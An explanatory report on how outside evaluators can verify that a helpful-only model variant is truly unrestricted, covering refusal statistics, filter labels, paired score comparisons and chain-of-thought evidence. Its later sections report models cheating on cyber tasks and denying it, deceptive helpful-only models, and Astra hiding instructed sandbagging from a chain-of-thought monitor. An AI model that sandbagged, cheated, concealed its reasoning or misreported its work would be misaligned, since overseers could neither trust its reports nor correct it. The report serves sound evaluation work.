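A developer may describe a model as helpful-only, but an evaluator who uses it through an interface cannot see how the developer trained it or which filters are running. The evaluator can count refusals on the test tasks, work out whether a filter or the model refused, and compare the variant with the released model on benign tasks. The evaluator can also look for safety deliberation in the chain of thought and compare scores with the developer's own. Passing any one of these checks does not prove that a variant is unrestricted.

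It helps to run the same checks on the released model, which is known to refuse. If both versions give similar results on hazardous tasks, either the check is too weak or the variant still has its safety training.

### Counting refusals

Evaluators have to measure the refusal rate on the tasks they will score. GPT-5.5 refused none of SecureBio's virology questions but often refused its protein-design tasks, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

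Even a count of zero leaves some uncertainty. If a model refuses a share *p* of prompts of a certain kind, the probability that it refuses none of *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Independent prompts, none refused | Upper 95% bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
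| 60 | 4.9% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge has 60 questions, and SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge has 96. Neither is large enough to rule out a refusal rate of 2%, even if the model answered every question.

The prompts must also be independent. Ten runs of 30 questions produce 300 responses, but a model that answers a question once will probably answer it again. With *m* runs per question and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same question, *N* responses are equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the 300 responses count as about 55, and the bound rises to about 5%. If all runs of a question always agree, they count as 30, and the bound is 9.5%.

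When a few refusals occur, the evaluator can report a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that OpenAI uses in its sandbagging tests of Astra. For 3 refusals in 300 independent prompts, the 95% interval for the refusal rate is 0.3% to 2.9%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the task. On a test of separate questions, a refusal rate of 1% lowers the score by at most one percentage point. On a long agentic task, one refusal may end the whole run. If a model has a 1% chance of refusing at each step, it has about a 40% chance of refusing at least once in 50 steps.

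The count also depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader that catches 80% of refusals raises the bound for 300 prompts from 1% to about 1.25%. Silent omissions are worse, because the grader may catch none of them. A model could also give a confident answer with errors only an expert would notice, and a grader without an answer key would count it as full compliance. Experts therefore need to read a sample of the answers, including some that the grader accepted.

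### Telling filters from the model

If a filter produced the refusal, the developer has left a system-level safeguard on and can quickly turn it off. When the model itself refuses, either some safety training remains or the model would have refused even without that training.

SecureBio has published an example of this check. On its agentic tasks that combine biology with programming, it labels a refusal "content filter" if the interface imposed it and "model refusal" if it came in the model's own reply. SecureBio found no content-filter refusals when it tested GPT-5.5, which supported OpenAI's statement that the biological filters were off.

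Counting refusals by classifiers together with the model's own can make a comparison between models unreliable. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts in BioTIER than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4's figure included refusals by classifiers. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once deployed.

The labels depend on the filter leaving a recognisable trace, such as an error code or a fixed message. An interface could pass a flagged request to another model, whose reply would look like an ordinary weak answer. Account controls also make the labels less reliable, because OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from a particular account. The evaluator could use the developer's logs to resolve such cases, but would then have to rely on the developer.

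### Comparing ability on benign tasks

If a variant scores lower than the released model on tasks that neither refuses, the training that removed its refusals may have damaged it, though a test with few tasks can detect only a large drop in score.

If two variants each score about 60% on 300 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 2.8 percentage points. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or 4 points. The 95% margin is then about 8 points, so a loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

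Giving both variants the same questions usually narrows the margin. Some questions are hard for both and some are easy for both, so much of the variation in one score also appears in the other and cancels out in the difference. Only questions that one variant answers correctly and the other does not affect the comparison. If the released model alone is right on *b* questions and the supplied variant alone is right on *c*, the difference in their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

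√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

For example, the released model might get 180 of 300 questions right and the variant 171. If 21 questions were answered correctly only by the released model and 12 only by the variant, the estimated loss is 3 points with a margin of error of 3.7, so the true result could be anywhere from a loss of about 7 points to a slight gain. Without pairing, the margin would be about 8 points, and the loss could be as large as 11. The benefit of pairing depends on how often the two models agree. If their answers were unrelated, they would differ on about 144 of the 300 questions, and pairing would not help.

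Two variants can differ in ability even when the test finds no statistically significant difference, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and check whether the confidence interval excludes it. In the example, the interval excludes a loss of 8 points but not one of 5. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 960 questions if the variants disagreed on a tenth of them.

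A test can also be too hard to reveal damage. OpenAI reports that the standard Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0% on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The matching Astra scores don't show that the helpful-only version is undamaged, because it could not have scored lower than the standard version.

A variant that scores the same as the released model may still be damaged. The developer may have raised its score with extra training in the subject, or the released model may have lost points by refusing some supposedly benign questions. Short questions may also miss damage that appears only in a long chain of thought. If the variant scores lower, the cause may be a different checkpoint rather than damage.

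### Comparing scores with the developer's

Matching one of the developer's published scores suggests that the evaluator has the intended model and has set it up properly. OpenAI and SecureBio gave Astra the same 322 virology questions. OpenAI's published results imply a refusal-corrected score of about 60%, and SecureBio's was 57.8%. Differences in the checkpoint, the settings or how each organisation identified refusals could explain this gap of about two points, so it is no cause for concern.

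But both scores came from safety-trained versions of Astra, so the match does not validate the helpful-only version. The evaluator could check that version only if the developer published its scores too. Even then, if the helpful-only training had damaged the model, the developer and the evaluator would both get the same low score.

An evaluator's score can differ from the developer's for reasons unrelated to safety training. One is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a cyber test by AISI in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. It also reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after staff found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts.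 The evaluator should rule out such causes before concluding that the variant is still restricted.

### What the chain of thought can show

An evaluator who has the full chain of thought can count how often it includes passages about whether to comply and compare that rate with the released model's, using the same statistics as for refusals. Such passages show that safety deliberation remains, but their absence is weaker evidence that it has gone.

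One reason is that the evaluator may not see all of the model's reasoning. Developers may supply only summaries, and many summaries were missing when AISI tested Astra on long cyber tasks. In another study, AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its reasoning analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Some models also generate no reasoning at the relevant point. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and AISI rarely found any reasoning attached to the actions it was studying.

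AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tasks. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they often did not acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention the cheating in their chains of thought.

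Unlike withholding help, cheating usually raises a score, but the study is still a reason not to rely on asking a variant whether it tried its best. A helpful-only variant's answer may be even less reliable than the released model's. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports far more deceptive behaviour by helpful-only GPT-5 than by the ordinary model.

A chain of thought without safety deliberation does not prove full effort either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. One cause is that Astra can control its chain of thought better. OpenAI tested how often its models followed instructions about how to write their chains of thought. In chains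 of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described a quiet, sunlit room, but its answer was correct.

The same control can hide deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on programming tasks and conceal it, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught none of the cases. The first stage of OpenAI's own monitoring system, which also reads actions and outputs, caught almost no sandbagging by either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

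OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra did not hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also found that Astra could not conceal long mathematical reasoning from a monitor that saw everything. This is not very reassuring here, because a model that knows the right answer needs hardly any reasoning to choose a wrong one.

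A passage about policy in a model's reasoning does not necessarily mean that the policy changed the answer. Ri and colleagues found that most swings between refusing and complying occurred when the outcome was already fixed. AISI likewise saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. A variant that mentions the rules in a fifth of its chains has some safety deliberation left, but the evaluator would need another experiment, such as one with matched questions, to find out whether that deliberation lowers the score.

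Reading the chain of thought is still useful because it can reveal problems that scores do not. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered 100% of the questions correctly, which suggested that it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. An evaluator could give a helpful-only variant the same kind of test.

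Automatic monitors need checking as well. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that staff had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. An evaluator who uses a monitor to count instances of safety deliberation could do the same.

### If the evaluator can fine-tune or look inside

An evaluator who can fine-tune the variant can test whether safety behaviour still limits its performance. If further anti-refusal training raises its score on hazardous tasks but not on benign ones, the variant was probably still restricted. Because such training can also add skill, the evaluator needs a comparison model given the same amount of harmless training. If the hazardous-task score does not change, that is some evidence that the variant was already unrestricted, unless the training was poor. In both cases the new score belongs to the retrained model, which the evaluator also has to check for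 damage.

An evaluator with access to internal activations can look for withholding that never appears in the text. Probes can often predict a refusal before a reasoning model has written anything, so the evaluator could compare this early signal in the released model and the variant. If it is just as strong in the variant, more of the safety training may remain than the variant's answers suggest. However, the signal may show only that the model recognises a dangerous request, which a fully compliant model would also do. A probe trained on the released model may also fail on the variant because retraining has changed the activations, in which case a weak signal would be little evidence that the variant is unrestricted.

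Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but OpenAI's results for Astra support its point.

### What evaluators have published

Published sources describe parts of this process but no complete check of a helpful-only variant. SecureBio published detailed refusal figures for GPT-5.5, but the checkpoints it tested still had their safety training. AISI's staff read transcripts from all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores, but AISI does not describe a similar review to check whether models withheld effort.

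In June 2026, METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. METR did not specify in its account whether that access covered the railfree version, and did not report testing whether that version was free of refusals or as capable as the final one. It may have run such tests without publishing them.

METR also asks developers for information that testing cannot provide. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. In an online comment, Sato wrote that METR's published report left out the checklist's specific wording and some details, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much the answers covered. Such answers can fill gaps in an evaluator's own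 checks, but only if the developer is candid.

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report how they checked for refusals and sandbagging, and how many samples were compromised by refusals. It also asks them to describe the safeguards on the tested system, but its glossary defines safeguards as protections "applied around a model or product". An evaluator could therefore list every filter without mentioning whether the model had been trained to refuse.

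### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the following to judge a score from a supposedly unrestricted variant:

- the checkpoint tested, its date, and any known differences from the released model
- which filters, account controls and safety training the developer removed, and which remained
- how the developer produced the variant, including any extra training in the subject of the test
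- the number of refusals and partial answers on each test, split between filters and the model, with scores before and after any correction
- the variant's and the released model's scores on the same benign questions, with the margin of error for the difference
- whether the evaluator saw the full chain of thought, summaries or neither, and how often safety deliberation appeared
- the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the token limit
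- which of these facts the evaluator checked, which it took from the developer, and whether the developer could edit or block the report
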